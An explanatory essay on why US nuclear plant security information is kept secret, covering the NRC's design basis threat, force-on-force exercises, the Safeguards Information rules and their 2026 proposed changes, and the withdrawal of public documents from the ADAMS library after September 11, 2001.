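# Secrecy of nuclear security information and the limits of public accountability

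## What nuclear plant security protects and why it is hard to judge from outside

A commercial nuclear power plant in the United States is a private business that must be ready to defeat an armed attack. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses and inspects civilian nuclear facilities, defines the numbers, weapons and tactics of the attacking force in what it calls the design basis threat (DBT). The company that holds the plant's licence, the licensee, must hire and equip guards who could stop that force. People who live near a plant have little information to judge its security by, because most of the details are secret, including the number of attackers in the DBT, the positions of the guards and what went wrong when a plant did badly in a test.

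### What an attacker would have to destroy

The rules for power plants are meant to prevent radiological sabotage. *Definitions*, in the government's online Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR), describes this as "any deliberate act directed against a plant or transport" that could endanger the public by exposure to radiation. The NRC applies a separate standard, for theft of bomb material, to two fuel factories in Virginia and Tennessee that handle highly enriched uranium.

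A plant site can hold dangerous fuel in three places. One is the reactor core, where uranium fuel gives off heat in a chain reaction. Operators can stop the chain reaction in seconds, but the fuel goes on producing heat long afterwards as its radioactive by-products decay, so water must keep cooling it. If cooling fails for long enough, the fuel melts and radioactive material may escape from the building. Attackers could therefore cause a release without blowing up the reactor, by stopping the cooling and keeping the operators from restoring it.

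Used fuel goes into a spent fuel pool, where deep water cools it and absorbs its radiation. In 2006 the NRC defined sabotage of a pool as draining it, so that the uncovered fuel heats up and may release fission products, the radioactive fragments of split atoms. After some years the fuel is cool enough for dry casks, which are heavy sealed containers that need no pumps or water. The NRC's proposed rule *Modernizing Security Requirements* (June 2026) rates a site with all its fuel in casks as a lower risk than a working reactor, because the casks are robust and there is no fuelled reactor to sabotage. The proposal would let licensees with casks outside an operating reactor's protected area stop planning against the DBT.

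The NRC's *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Commercial Power Reactors* for 2025 defines a target set as the "minimum combination of equipment or operator actions" whose loss would probably lead to significant core damage, or to a pool losing its water and exposing the fuel. Suppose a plant has an electric pump, a steam-driven pump and a hand-operated valve, any of which can keep the core cool. The three together are a target set, so attackers would have to disable all of them, and guards succeed if they save any one. But a plant may have several target sets, and attackers can choose the easiest one while guards have to cover them all. A plant's list of target sets is so sensitive because attackers could use it to find the least they would need to destroy.

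The rule in force in July 2026, eCFR's *Requirements for physical protection of licensed activities in nuclear power reactors*, requires licensees to prevent "significant core damage and spent fuel sabotage". The June 2026 proposal would replace that goal with a limit on the radiation dose from any release. Lyman (2026), a long-standing critic, objected in *The NRC is Regulating Nuclear Security like it's September 10, 2001* that guards could then fail to stop a meltdown as severe as the one at Three Mile Island in 1979 without the NRC counting it as sabotage, since the projected doses would stay within the limit. Lyman directs nuclear power safety at the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group. The NRC says existing reactors would meet the new goal by continuing to prevent core damage. Both statements can be true, because the NRC is describing how existing plants could comply and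 Lyman is describing what the new text would permit.

The security rule, which Executive Order 14300 of May 2025 prompted, was still a proposal in late October 2026. On 28 October, gHale (2026) reported in *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK’d* that a different measure was the first major reactor rule to become final under that order.

### Who defends, who sets the standard and who checks

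Private guards, employed by the licensee directly or through a contractor, defend the plant. The licensee's security plan, which the NRC must approve, describes how they will respond to an attack. The eCFR text, which is public, requires at least ten armed responders inside the protected area at all times. Each licensee determines how many it needs and records the number in its plan, which the public may not read.

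The NRC sets the DBT. *Nuclear Power Plants* (2006) gives a detailed public account of how the NRC rewrote it after the attacks of September 11, 2001. The report is by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. The NRC's threat staff review information from intelligence and law enforcement agencies rather than gathering their own. They judge which weapons and tactics terrorists could plausibly use against an American plant and make recommendations to the NRC's commissioners, who decide.

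The DBT is the attack that the NRC thinks a plant must be able to defeat, and it is deliberately smaller than the worst attack imaginable. In 2003 the commissioners asked what a private security force could reasonably be expected to handle. The DBT does not include attacks from the air. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Power Plant Security and Vulnerabilities*, the NRC decided in 2009 that new plants must have design features to limit the damage from a large airliner, but rejected proposals to make existing reactors protect against one. A plant may therefore meet the standard in full and still be vulnerable to an attack that the standard leaves out.

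The NRC also inspects the plants, so it judges licensees against a standard it wrote. Its most demanding test is the force-on-force exercise, a mock attack that it ran at each site every three years under the programme in place in 2025. Inspectors study the site, rehearse attacks on a model of it and write scenarios with advice from US Special Operations Command. Mock attackers then try to reach a target set and simulate its destruction while the plant's guards try to stop them. The exercise uses electronic equipment in place of bullets and explosives. The NRC gives advance notice partly because a second set of guards must protect the real plant during the exercise, according to its *Backgrounder on Force-on-Force Security Inspections*.

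The commissioners voted on 3 April 2026 for a security inspection programme that will change these exercises and use about half the previous resources. The NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Security Inspection Program* (2026) presents the programme as a sharper focus on what matters most, with licensees helping to write the attack scenarios and the NRC keeping the power to approve them. After the 2026–2028 cycle, the NRC plans to observe a single licensee-conducted exercise.

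Congress and the courts oversee the NRC rather than the plants. Congress passed the law that requires the security exercises every three years. The NRC sends an annual report to one Senate committee and one House committee, with a public part and a non-public enclosure that gives more detail on each finding. Committees can also hold hearings or ask the GAO to investigate. Federal courts of appeals can hear challenges to the NRC's rules and licensing decisions, but only when someone with standing brings a case, and judges then review the agency's reasoning without testing the guards.

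### The problem

Details of a plant's defences may help an attacker, but without those details an outsider cannot tell a well-defended plant from a badly defended one. The licensees of both plants will say that they meet the NRC's requirements, and neither is allowed to publish the evidence. The licensees and the regulator have the evidence, but they also have reasons to report success.

A mock attack tests a plant's guards against a threat, and outsiders can see neither. A pass may mean that the guards are good, that the DBT is modest, or that the exercise was easier than it should have been. GAO staff watched one exercise in which a lapse in protecting the scenario may have given the guards advance knowledge and improved their performance. Someone who saw only the result would have had no reason to suspect this.

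Secrecy hides strong security as well as weak. A licensee with excellent guards cannot prove it to nearby residents, who get the same reassurance whether or not it is deserved. The GAO found that withholding the information had made it difficult for the NRC to "alleviate concerns" about security.

The licensee's reasons to report success are mostly financial. The industry estimated that plants had spent more than $1.2 billion on security improvements between September 2001 and the GAO's study, and a serious inspection finding brings more inspections and more spending. The NRC has a less obvious reason to report success, because it approved the security plan of any plant that turns out to be weak. It is also under orders to save money, since Executive Order 14300 directs it to "reduce unnecessary burdens" in reactor security.

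By 1998, guards at 27 of the 57 plants tested had failed to stop the mock attackers. According to Lyman, the embarrassed industry pressed the NRC to end the testing programme, which it did that summer, and the NRC reversed its decision only after dissenting staff went to the press. Lyman thinks the 2026 plan to let licensees run the exercises revives an old industry proposal that gives plants too many chances to bias the test in their own favour.

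This account comes from a committed opponent, and a motive to report success is not evidence of false reporting. Some pressures also work the other way. A plant's owner stands to lose an enormously expensive asset in a successful attack, and the NRC publishes the number of exercises that guards fail. NRC staff wrote in 2026 that watching the exercises had given them insights "difficult to replicate elsewhere", such as ways to keep guards from shooting one another. That is a good argument for realistic tests, but a plant's neighbours can't tell from it how realistic the next one will be.

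### Four things that can be secret

The case for withholding security information is different for the standard, the defences, the test results and the reasons for decisions, so it is better to consider them separately. Arguments about secrecy tend to treat them as a single thing.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) publishes a general description of the design basis threat, the standard for the attacks that plants must be able to defend against, but withholds the details. There is a serious argument for this secrecy. An attacker who knew the exact figures could plan to exceed them, and since plants share the standard, one disclosure would affect them all. But the standard contains nothing about the layout of any particular plant, and it determines how much protection the public gets, which is as much a political choice as a technical one. Partial disclosure is also possible. The Government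 Accountability Office told the public that the commissioners had left out two weapons that NRC staff thought terrorists could plausibly use, but did not name them.

The case for secrecy is strongest for a plant's defences, because details such as the position of a guard post or a gap in a camera's view would directly help an attacker but are of almost no use to a voter. The NRC can still describe in general terms the kinds of measures a plant has taken. Its *Power Reactor Security Requirements* (2009) mentions increased patrols among the improvements after September 11, but withholds the specifics as Safeguards Information, the NRC's category for protected but unclassified security details.

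Test results fall in between. A failed exercise may reveal a weakness, and the NRC says it withholds the details of its more serious findings for this reason. But licensees have to correct or compensate for a weakness promptly. After that, an account of it is less useful to an attacker, though it may still show how the guards move or how the site is laid out. The argument for secrecy therefore supports a delay better than it supports permanent silence. It is weaker still for withholding a bare statement, some years later, that a named plant passed or failed. The best argument for withholding even that is that a record of repeated failure could draw attackers to a plant that is still weak, but the people living near such a plant also have the most reason to want the record.

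Blanket secrecy is hardest to justify for the reasons behind decisions. Some of those reasons rest on intelligence whose disclosure would expose a source, but many do not. The GAO found that the commissioners had no explicit criteria for what was unreasonable to ask of a private guard force, and recommended that they adopt some. NRC officials answered that detailed criteria would reduce the commissioners' discretion. Whatever its merits, that objection has nothing to do with keeping information from terrorists.

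Outsiders also cannot settle disputes about a decision without seeing the reasons for it. During the 2003 revision, the threat staff dropped certain weapons from their draft after the industry objected. NRC officials told the GAO that the changes came from further analysis of the intelligence and of what defences were reasonable, not from the objections. The GAO concluded only that the process "created the appearance" of industry influence. In *Testimony of POGO's Danielle Brian before House Subcommittee on National Security*, the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight went further and told Congress that the GAO had documented "inappropriate influence". To judge which account is right, an outsider would need to see the staff's reasoning from before and after the meetings with industry.

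### Who would receive the information

Who can see each of these things also matters. Anything on a public website is available to attackers as well as to everyone else. Attackers differ, however, in how much they already know. The DBT has long included a knowledgeable insider who helps them, and someone who works at the plant may already know much of what secrecy is meant to hide.

Neighbours need a conclusion about the plant's security that they have reason to trust, so they can decide whether to oppose a licence or where to live. A map of the guard posts would not help them much. Legislators need more detail because they can change the law or the budget. The statute gives the NRC's full annual report to two committees, so most members of Congress have only the public version unless they ask for more.

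Courts and the NRC hearing boards that decide licensing disputes need evidence on the point at issue. Access to protected information in NRC hearings is narrow. Under eCFR definitions, a participant has a "need to know" such information only if it is necessary to argue or decide a specific claim and the participant has the knowledge or training to use it effectively.

Independent experts could check whether the assumptions behind a test were sensible, which neighbours and most legislators cannot do for themselves. But experts have little to check without access, and if they get it, they are not allowed to publish the protected details that support their conclusions.

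Unlike the public, guards know the plant's security plan, because they have to carry it out. They may also see whether every post is filled on a night shift or whether an exercise resembled a real attack. But each guard usually knows only one plant. A guard who thinks that plant is badly defended can say so in general terms, but is not allowed to give the public the details that would show whether the guard is right.

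## How the Safeguards Information rules work

In June 1980, Congress added section 147 to the Atomic Energy Act. The section, now in the U.S. Code under *The Public Health and Welfare*, requires the NRC to prohibit the unauthorised disclosure of certain security details about nuclear plants and materials. These details are called Safeguards Information (SGI), and a guard who published them would break the law. Because SGI is unclassified, section 147 and the NRC's own regulations restrict it, rather than the system that governs secret and top secret documents.

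### What Congress let the NRC withhold

Section 147 covers information that "specifically identifies" the detailed arrangements of a licensee or licence applicant, so a general essay on guarding reactors would not qualify. These arrangements include how a company guards its nuclear material, how it accounts for plutonium and enriched uranium, and where it keeps equipment vital to a reactor's safety.

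Congress also requires the NRC to determine that disclosure "could reasonably be expected" to have a significant adverse effect on public health and safety or on national security, by "significantly increasing the likelihood of theft, diversion, or sabotage". The NRC does not have to show that anyone is planning an attack or looking for the information. It cannot count a licensee's embarrassment or expense as harm.

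Even when information passes the test, the NRC may apply only "the minimum restrictions needed" to protect the public. Whenever it issues a regulation or order under section 147, it must send Congress a report that identifies the type of information, justifies the finding of harm and explains, with alternatives, why lighter restrictions would be inadequate. Until May 2000, it also had to report quarterly to Congress on how it was applying the rules. That requirement lapsed sixteen months before the attacks of September 11, 2001, so Congress had no routine account of how the NRC applied the rules during the years when the category grew fastest.

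The NRC cannot use section 147 to keep information from the authorised committees of Congress or to prohibit disclosure of the routes and quantities of nuclear waste and spent fuel shipments. Its regulations do protect the "schedules and itineraries" of specific shipments until ten days after the last one in a series. A protected itinerary presumably differs from a public route by including dates and times.

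Someone who thinks the NRC has applied section 147 wrongly can sue under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which gives the public a right to request federal records. The judge decides the matter afresh and may read the document in private, and the agency must justify withholding it. Court review is a meaningful check, but it has two gaps. A judge who agrees that a document is SGI cannot order its release, however strong the public interest, because FOIA exempts information that another statute protects. FOIA also applies only to agency records, so it does not normally cover a document that has never left a licensee's files.

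Anyone who breaks the rules, not only a licensee, can face a civil fine, and a wilful violation is a felony, as the NRC explained in its final rule, *Protection of Safeguards Information* (2008). The duty to protect the information continues after a guard or engineer leaves the job.

### How the category grew after September 11

The NRC can extend the rules by regulation, after asking for public comment, or by an order to particular licensees, for which section 147 doesn't require public comment. After September 11 it used orders. Some added new types of protected information at plants that already had SGI programmes. Others applied the rules to companies that had never had such a programme. For example, makers of certain products containing radioactive material received an order in November 2003.

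Disclosing much of what these newcomers held would have done less harm than disclosing a reactor's security plan, so some of the orders created a less restrictive class, Safeguards Information–Modified Handling. People still had to keep this information from the public as SGI, but the precautions were somewhat easier to follow.

By then the published regulations no longer matched what the NRC was requiring. The NRC proposed a new rule in February 2005 and revised the proposal in October 2006, partly because Congress had changed the law on fingerprinting. Before the Energy Policy Act of 2005, the NRC could require fingerprints for access to SGI only through companies that held or sought a licence for a power reactor. The Act extended the requirement to people involved in any activity the NRC regulates. The final rule was published in October 2008 and took effect on 23 February 2009.

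The 2008 rule put the orders' requirements into the regulations and extended them to more kinds of companies, including equipment vendors. It required background checks on people who wanted access. It also expanded the list of protected information, which now expressly included uncorrected weaknesses in a security system.

The revised proposal drew ten letters: six from industry, two from state governments, one from a university with a research reactor and one from an individual. Most of the responses to the rule, which limits what the public may know, therefore came from organisations that already had the information or would have to protect it.

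The NRC stated in the final rule that these were the minimum restrictions it found necessary. It reasoned that disclosure could make a plant's security a weaker deterrent and help attackers plan. That is plausible, but the same reasoning would justify withholding almost any security detail, so it does not explain why these restrictions were the minimum. Under Section 147, the fuller explanation belongs in the report to Congress.

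### What counts as Safeguards Information

Under the rules in force in July 2026, anyone who "produces, receives, or acquires" SGI must protect it (section 73.21 of eCFR's *Protection of Safeguards Information*). On a plain reading, that includes a journalist who receives a leaked security plan. Section 73.21 also determines how strictly each facility must handle the information. Power reactors must follow the full requirements of section 73.22, while research reactors and other non-power reactors with nuclear material of moderate or low strategic significance follow the lighter requirements of section 73.23. The full requirements apply by default to anything not mentioned in the rules.

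Section 73.22 in the eCFR lists the protected information. It includes a plant's security plan, its patrol routes and duress codes, and the size, weapons and arrival times of the forces that would respond to an attack. It also includes the adversary characteristics document, which details the design basis threat (DBT). Drawings and alarm layouts are protected only if the public could not easily discern what they show, so a drawing that shows only a fence visible from the road is not protected.

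For most items on the list, the NRC has in effect applied the harm test in advance to the whole type. An employee who marks an alarm layout does not have to ask whether that particular layout would help an attacker. The list repeats the harm test only for documents outside the specific descriptions, such as an engineering analysis that reveals details of a site. Deciding by type makes sense because a guard supervisor with a stack of papers needs a rule that is quick to apply and hard to get wrong, but it also makes harmless documents of a listed type secret.

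An employee of the licensee often decides whether a document contains SGI, so a licensee may be the first to judge whether a record of its own failings is secret. The first page of each such document must carry the name of the authorised individual who made the decision, the date and a warning about penalties. Employees who deliberately release SGI risk prosecution, but section 73.22 contains no penalty for marking documents unnecessarily, so a cautious employee will tend to mark a document when in doubt.

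The marking rules also make it harder to release part of a document later. Every page must be marked "Safeguards Information", but only letters to and from the NRC must also show which passages are protected, and this requirement does not cover their attachments. Someone who wants to publish the harmless parts of a long report may have to work out from scratch which parts those are.

### Who may see it, and how they must handle it

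A person needs three things to get access:

- a need to know, meaning that the person requires the particular information for an authorised task;
- an FBI check of criminal history records, based on fingerprints;
- a finding that the person is trustworthy and reliable, usually from a background check.

The need-to-know requirement keeps ordinary citizens from getting access to SGI. A retired police chief with a spotless record who lives next to a plant could pass both checks and still have no right to read its security plan, because being concerned about the plant is not an authorised task. Participants in NRC licensing hearings can argue for access, and the presiding officer settles disputes over their need to know. Companies that want to build a reactor may also need SGI before they have a licence, and the NRC (2025) publishes a brochure to help them apply for access.

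The NRC exempts some people from the fingerprinting and background checks because of their jobs, but they must still have a need to know. The exemptions cover members of Congress who request SGI for oversight, state and local officials who plan for security incidents, and certain foreign representatives. The NRC made them for practical reasons, such as not having to stop and fingerprint a police commander during an attack.

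People who have the information must keep it under their control or lock it in a security container that gives no sign of its contents. They may send it by first-class post in two sealed envelopes, with no markings on the outer one. Electronic handling is stricter. SGI must stay on a stand-alone computer, with no connection to any network that unauthorised people can use. Unless the computer is inside a locked container, it must start up from a removable drive that is locked in a container after use. Except in an emergency, people may discuss SGI by telephone only on secure equipment that the NRC has approved.

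A document must leave the category when it no longer meets the criteria. But section 73.22 sets no general expiry date or timetable for reviewing old documents, so someone has to notice that the criteria no longer apply. Whoever removes the marking must also consider the mosaic effect, the possibility that the document could reveal something sensitive when combined with other public information. The decision belongs to the NRC, or to someone acting with the NRC's approval or in consultation with whoever made the original determination.

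### When a weakness has been repaired

The most important rule for public accountability concerns inspection reports. Under section 73.22, the parts of a report that disclose "uncorrected defects, weaknesses, or vulnerabilities" are SGI. Once a weakness is corrected, its disclosure is "subject to an assessment". The assessment must consider the effect on other licensees with similar security systems and "trending analyses", which probably means what a series of reports would reveal about a plant.

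This comes close to delaying disclosure rather than preventing it permanently, but a repair does not entitle anyone to the information. The assessment has no deadline, and its factors are broad enough to justify either release or continued secrecy. Even after a repair, the parts of a report that describe details of the security system remain protected on a separate ground, which applies even if everything they describe works perfectly.

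Suppose, for example, that an intrusion sensor fails on a plant's inner fence. Until someone repairs it, an intruder could cross a 40-metre stretch without setting off an alarm.

The operator in the alarm station notices the fault and tells the shift supervisor and the guards who cover that part of the fence. All of them have passed the checks and need the information to do their jobs. A reactor operator on the same shift may have passed the same checks but has no need to know where the gap is. The supervisor wants to call the security manager at home, but can describe the gap on an ordinary phone only if the fault counts as an emergency or as a security event that the licensee must report to the NRC. Otherwise, the supervisor can only ask the manager to come in.

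The supervisor then posts a guard at the gap. A passing driver who sees the guard and tells a friend probably breaks no law, because anyone on the road could see the same thing. In the morning, a technician repairing the sensor learns its location and wiring, but not how the guards would respond to an intruder there. The work order contains the sensor's location, so it has to stay on a stand-alone computer. The plant's ordinary maintenance system can hold only an entry too vague to reveal the gap.

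During the repair, an NRC inspector assigned to the matter can learn everything about the fault. So can the local police commander, if officers might have to respond at that part of the fence. A congressional committee with authority over the NRC can demand the details, but it would have to know to ask. A resident who writes to ask whether all the fence alarms are working will not learn about the fault.

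Three days later the technician replaces the sensor, which corrects the weakness. If the sensor failed because of a design flaw and four other plants use the same model, there is a strong case for saying nothing until those plants have replaced theirs. If it was a one-off failure, the assessment could support publishing a short statement that a fence alarm failed and the licensee repaired it within three days. The sensor's location, its wiring and the temporary guard post would remain secret.

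The resident could learn from such a statement that the failure happened and how long it lasted, but not whether an intruder could have reached anything important through the gap. If nobody chose to publish the statement, the resident would have to request a record without knowing it existed.

### The 2026 proposal on computers and calls

The security rule that the NRC proposed in June 2026 would relax the electronic restrictions. Licensees could keep SGI on a central computer system and let authorised people view it from networked computers. Users would see an image of the document, while the file stayed on the central system. That system would need the security controls that the National Institute of Standards and Technology specifies for Controlled Unclassified Information, the government-wide category for sensitive unclassified material.

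People could also discuss SGI on calls using commercially available encryption without first getting NRC approval for the technology, provided the encryption met the federal standard. Draft guidance would cover precautions such as turning off recording and transcription. *Draft Regulatory Guides* (2026) includes a draft revision of the NRC's guide to protecting SGI, which the agency released with the proposal.

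The NRC now considers the current rules "very restrictive" for unclassified information. It argues that they do not fit the present threat, because the DBT focuses on attackers who do not work for a foreign state. It also argues that cybersecurity has matured since it last changed the rules, and that stand-alone computers burden companies designing new reactors, because these companies need to work on security and engineering together. Chairman Ho K. Nieh said in the NRC announcement that the agency's security regulations had reflected "the threats and technologies of the past".

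This view is a change from 2008, when the NRC described SGI, without any sign of regret, as information that people handled more like classified material than like other sensitive unclassified information. A later NRC staff review of the handling guide, *Regulatory Guide Periodic Review*, recorded no known technical or regulatory issues, but its main finding was that the guide agreed with the regulation, which shows little about whether the restrictions were too strict.

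The present rules treat paper and electronic copies unevenly. An engineer may mail a security plan to a colleague first class but may not open it on an office computer with an ordinary network connection. Still, a thief who steals an envelope gets one document, while an intruder in a central system might copy many without anyone noticing. Keeping the file on a central machine reduces that risk but does not remove it, since malicious software on the viewer's computer could record the screen. The argument about foreign states is weaker than it looks, because a terrorist group could buy or download files that a more capable hacker had stolen.

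The electronic changes concern people who already have access to SGI, so they would not open any of it to the public. They could help outsiders indirectly, because an independent expert with clearance might be able to read a document without travelling to a stand-alone computer.

Another part of the proposal could reduce the amount of information available to release. Licensees would no longer have to send the NRC written follow-ups on security events that they must report within 15 minutes or eight hours. The NRC reasons that its own follow-up would document serious events well enough, and that inspectors could deal with minor ones at their next routine visit. The public record of a corrected weakness would then depend more on what the inspectors chose to write down.

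None of this was final by late October 2026. In February the NRC planned to publish the final rule on 23 November, according to its *Rulemaking Activities Planned* (2026). Nuclear News' *NRC provides timeline update on rules, meeting EO deadline* (2026) reported that this was also the deadline under Executive Order 14300. The month-long public comment period ended on 27 July. By 1 September the expected publication date had slipped to 12 January 2027, according to the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026), which draws on the NRC's website.

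*Executive Order Review Search Results*, the government's list of regulations awaiting White House review, also did not include the rule in about the third week of October. The review may not have started or may have already finished, so the rule's absence gives little indication of when it will be ready. Until a final version takes effect, licensees must keep using stand-alone computers and NRC-approved telephones.

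## How public nuclear documents were withdrawn and screened after September 11

After September 11, 2001, the NRC withdrew drawings, emergency plans, risk studies and inspection records from its public document library. It had chosen to publish these documents, often when no law required it to, and residents and advocacy groups had used them to argue about licences and safety. The NRC says it never allowed Safeguards Information into the library. No statute made the documents secret, so the NRC had to write its own test for which ones to withdraw.

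### The first closure

The NRC kept most of its recent papers in the Agencywide Documents Access and Management System (ADAMS), an electronic library introduced in 1999. Before the attacks, staff automatically put much of the agency's information in the public part of ADAMS "without consistent scrutiny for sensitivity", according to the *Task Force Report on Public Disclosure of Security-Related Information* (Cyr and Reyes, 2005). Cyr was the NRC's general counsel and Reyes its senior manager.

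On 4 October 2001 the NRC told its staff that it would withdraw the Plant Information Books and the emergency plans for specific facilities. NRC's *Update on Web Site and ADAMS Review* (2001) acknowledged that people could still find both on microfiche or paper around the country, but said the agency would no longer make them "conveniently available". The NRC then took down its entire website, on 10 October according to a later account by its chairman, or on the afternoon of 11 October according to the trade journal OGJ. The site came back on 17 October with very little on it.

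Accounts differ on whether ADAMS closed too. Cyr and Reyes wrote that it closed temporarily. But FDLP, the federal programme that supplies documents to libraries, has published slides in which the NRC's librarians list increased use of ADAMS among the effects of the website's closure. Calls and e-mails from the public doubled.

The NRC removed more than 1,000 documents, according to Nextgov's *NRC library goes off-line* (2004). In November 2001 Representative Edward Markey asked for a list of the documents and the reasons for removing them. Three years later the NRC expressed regret for the delay and sent Markey a list of categories instead. The categories included reactor emergency plans, data tables on spent fuel pools, procedures for abnormal operating conditions and reports on earlier mock attacks. The only reason the NRC gave was that terrorists might find the documents useful.

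### From "significant benefit" to "useful"

In April 2002, NRC staff sent the commissioners revised screening criteria in a memo that the agency later attached to a letter to Congress (NRC, 2006). Staff would withhold information only if it gave an attacker a "clear and significant benefit". If they were still unsure after weighing the benefits and drawbacks of withholding it, they would release it.

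The criteria applied to new documents and those already withdrawn, so staff did not have to review everything else in ADAMS. The commissioners approved this in May 2002 but asked for a limited audit, in which staff could search the public library for "a few sensitive words or phrases" (Vietti-Cook, 2002, *Staff Requirements*). Such a search would miss a revealing drawing that contained none of the chosen words.

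In May 2004 the commissioners lowered the threshold, requiring staff to withhold anything that "could reasonably be expected to be useful" to terrorists in planning or carrying out an attack. This was a considerable change, because a map of evacuation routes might be useful to an attacker without offering any clear and significant benefit. The new test was also easier to meet than Congress's test for Safeguards Information, which requires a significant increase in risk. The NRC could therefore withhold its less sensitive documents on weaker evidence of harm than its most sensitive ones, at least until someone requested them under FOIA.

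Staff turned the new standard into guidance for power reactors in SECY-04-0191, a paper dated 19 October 2004. Six days later the NRC (2004) closed ADAMS to the public. CNN and NBC News had just reported on information in ADAMS, according to Route Fifty's *NRC yanks online docket amid terror concerns* (2004). The concern was mainly about research reactors and companies that hold radioactive materials, whereas the 2001 review had focused on power reactors and certain fuel facilities.

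ADAMS then held hundreds of thousands of records, and staff added about 200 a day. The NRC told Markey that it had no immediate way to remove only the suspect records. It restored hearing documents first and planned to restore other reactor documents next and nuclear materials documents last. When Markey also asked for a list of what the NRC had removed this time, the agency promised another list of categories, which it expected to finish in 2005.

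### What a reviewer asks

The commissioners approved the reactor guidance on 9 November 2004 (Vietti-Cook, 2004, *Staff Requirements*). The guidance, *Withholding Sensitive Unclassified Information Concerning Nuclear Power Reactors from Public Disclosure* (Reyes, 2004), mostly concerns documents about how a plant is built and run. A reviewer considers what kind of attack the information might help, how much harm that attack could do, and whether an attacker could get the same information elsewhere. The possible attacks are not limited to the design basis threat, so a reviewer can seldom clear a document by arguing that nobody would attempt the attack it might help.

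The reviewer judges a drawing by its level of detail. A rough site plan that shows only what a passer-by could see is generally public, but a drawing that shows doorways, stairways or the position of equipment inside a building is not, even though armed guards protect that equipment.

A plant's location is public because anyone can look it up. Even so, the NRC's list for Markey included documents containing facility coordinates among those it had not restored. The locations of nearby pipelines, dams and chemical works may be restricted, because reviewers should follow the policies of the agencies that regulate those facilities.

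Accident analyses normally use cautious assumptions to show that a plant can cope with a specified fault or natural hazard. Reviewers release them because they do not show realistically how a structure would fail. Reyes contrasts a public study of a building in high winds with a non-public study of the same kind of structure against an explosive charge.

The reviewer first checks whether an inspection report concerns security. If it does, the NRC withholds it. A report on ordinary safety is public unless it describes an uncorrected weakness that an attacker could use. The NRC usually withholds information about the plant's current condition, such as a safety pump that is out of service, until it is out of date.

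Staff had been withholding risk studies that identify a plant's important safety systems, but Reyes thought there was "little or no benefit" in hiding a list that was already in the open literature. Even the combinations of system failures that would damage a core, which resemble the target sets that plants guard closely, were public. The NRC could still hope to make it harder to find out where the components were in a particular plant. Reyes added that in some cases it might be better to change a plant's security on the assumption that attackers already had the information.

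Reviewers usually released or withheld whole documents, so a long engineering report could be kept out of ADAMS because of one detailed floor plan. Anyone who requested the report under FOIA, however, was entitled to a line-by-line review and to any harmless parts that staff could separate.

Licensees submit many of these documents. They ask the NRC to withhold sensitive information under section 2.390 of its regulations, which also covers trade secrets. The NRC waives the usual sworn statement of reasons when the information concerns physical protection. Staff had planned since 2002 to help companies identify and mark sensitive passages before submitting documents. In November 2005, NRC's *Control of Sensitive Unclassified Nonsafeguards Information Related to Nuclear Power Reactors* (2005) gave reactor licensees instructions on handling such information. In December, NRC's *Control of Security-Related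 Sensitive Unclassified Non-Safeguards Information* (2005) gave matching instructions to companies that use nuclear materials.

ADAMS held about 821,000 records in March 2007, and about half of the new ones were public. The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of NRC's Process for Placing Documents* (2007) examined a tenth of the 6,559 records added in December 2006. It found that the agency's guidance did not clearly explain the placement of about 14 percent of the non-public documents and 17 percent of the public ones. One of the unexplained non-public documents was a letter to a Michigan public-interest group with "public" handwritten at the bottom. These figures are not an error rate for security screening, because the auditors did not conclude that all these records were in the wrong place, and staff also withhold records for privacy and commercial reasons. But they suggest that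 an outsider could not have predicted from the guidance which records would be public.

### The mosaic effect

A reviewer can read a document carefully and still not know whether it is safe to release, because details that would be of little use to an attacker alone can become useful when combined with other sources. This is called the mosaic effect. For example, a licence application might give the thickness of a wall, a contractor's brochure might include a photograph of a pump room, and a county planning file might contain an old floor plan. Together, these might show where the pump is and what protects it.

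Courts accept this argument for some government records. Cyr and Reyes cite a 2003 case in which the Customs Service withheld figures on cargo inspections at seaports, because someone could have combined them with other data to evade the law.

Screening documents for what they might reveal in combination has no clear stopping point. A reviewer can check whether a drawing shows a stairway, but judging what the drawing might reveal alongside other documents means considering all of them, including those in private hands and those not yet written. The 821,000 records in ADAMS alone make about 337 billion pairs. Almost any true fact about a plant could reveal something sensitive in some imaginable combination, so reviewers always have a reason to withhold a document and can never show that it is harmless in every combination.

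By law, an official may classify a compilation of unclassified facts only after finding that together they reveal something the separate facts do not. Cyr and Reyes understood that agencies used the mosaic argument sparingly, and advised that it could not normally protect information readily available to the public.

That last limit is weaker than it looks, because the NRC's task force did not count "practically obscure" information as publicly available, and this included anything once public but now hard to find. An agency could withdraw a document, wait until copies became scarce and then argue that the information was no longer public. The task force also warned that once staff had released a fact in one document, they would find it very hard to withhold it in another. It therefore recommended stopping sensitive documents before they reached the public library. Staff were supposed to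 release a document when in doubt in 2002, but by 2005 they had good reason to withhold it.

### Copies the NRC could not take back

Until 1999 the NRC paid more than 80 local libraries, mostly near power reactors, to keep collections of licensing documents. When the funding ended, most of the libraries kept their collections and became the owners. Private companies also sold copies. NRC staff accepted in 2002 that such documents might remain public.

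By October 2006, investigators from the NRC's Inspector General had visited 25 of these libraries and obtained documents that the agency had removed from ADAMS. In the House Science Committee Democrats' *Letter to Chairman, Nuclear Regulatory Commission, Concerning Status of Documents* (2006), Representative Bart Gordon called the policy "simply muddled" and argued that the same information could not be both a threat and of no consequence.

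The NRC replied that the sensitive material was old, small in quantity and less sensitive than Safeguards Information, and that plants had improved their security since. It also doubted that retrieving the documents would be worth the cost. An NRC employee had once removed the collection from the public library in Pottstown, Pennsylvania, near the Limerick plant, but the agency promptly returned it because the removal was against its policy.

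The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) defended the decision to leave the collections alone. It argued that a local library serves the people who live near a plant, while anyone in the world can search an online database. It also said that the availability of such reports had never caused a security hazard, though that is hard to establish. The distinction between libraries and the internet is reasonable, but it does not answer a complaint from David Lochbaum, a nuclear safety engineer at the Union of Concerned Scientists (UCS). Lochbaum could read documents in local libraries that the NRC refused to provide from its own public reading room, even though a person had to contact or visit the reading room too.

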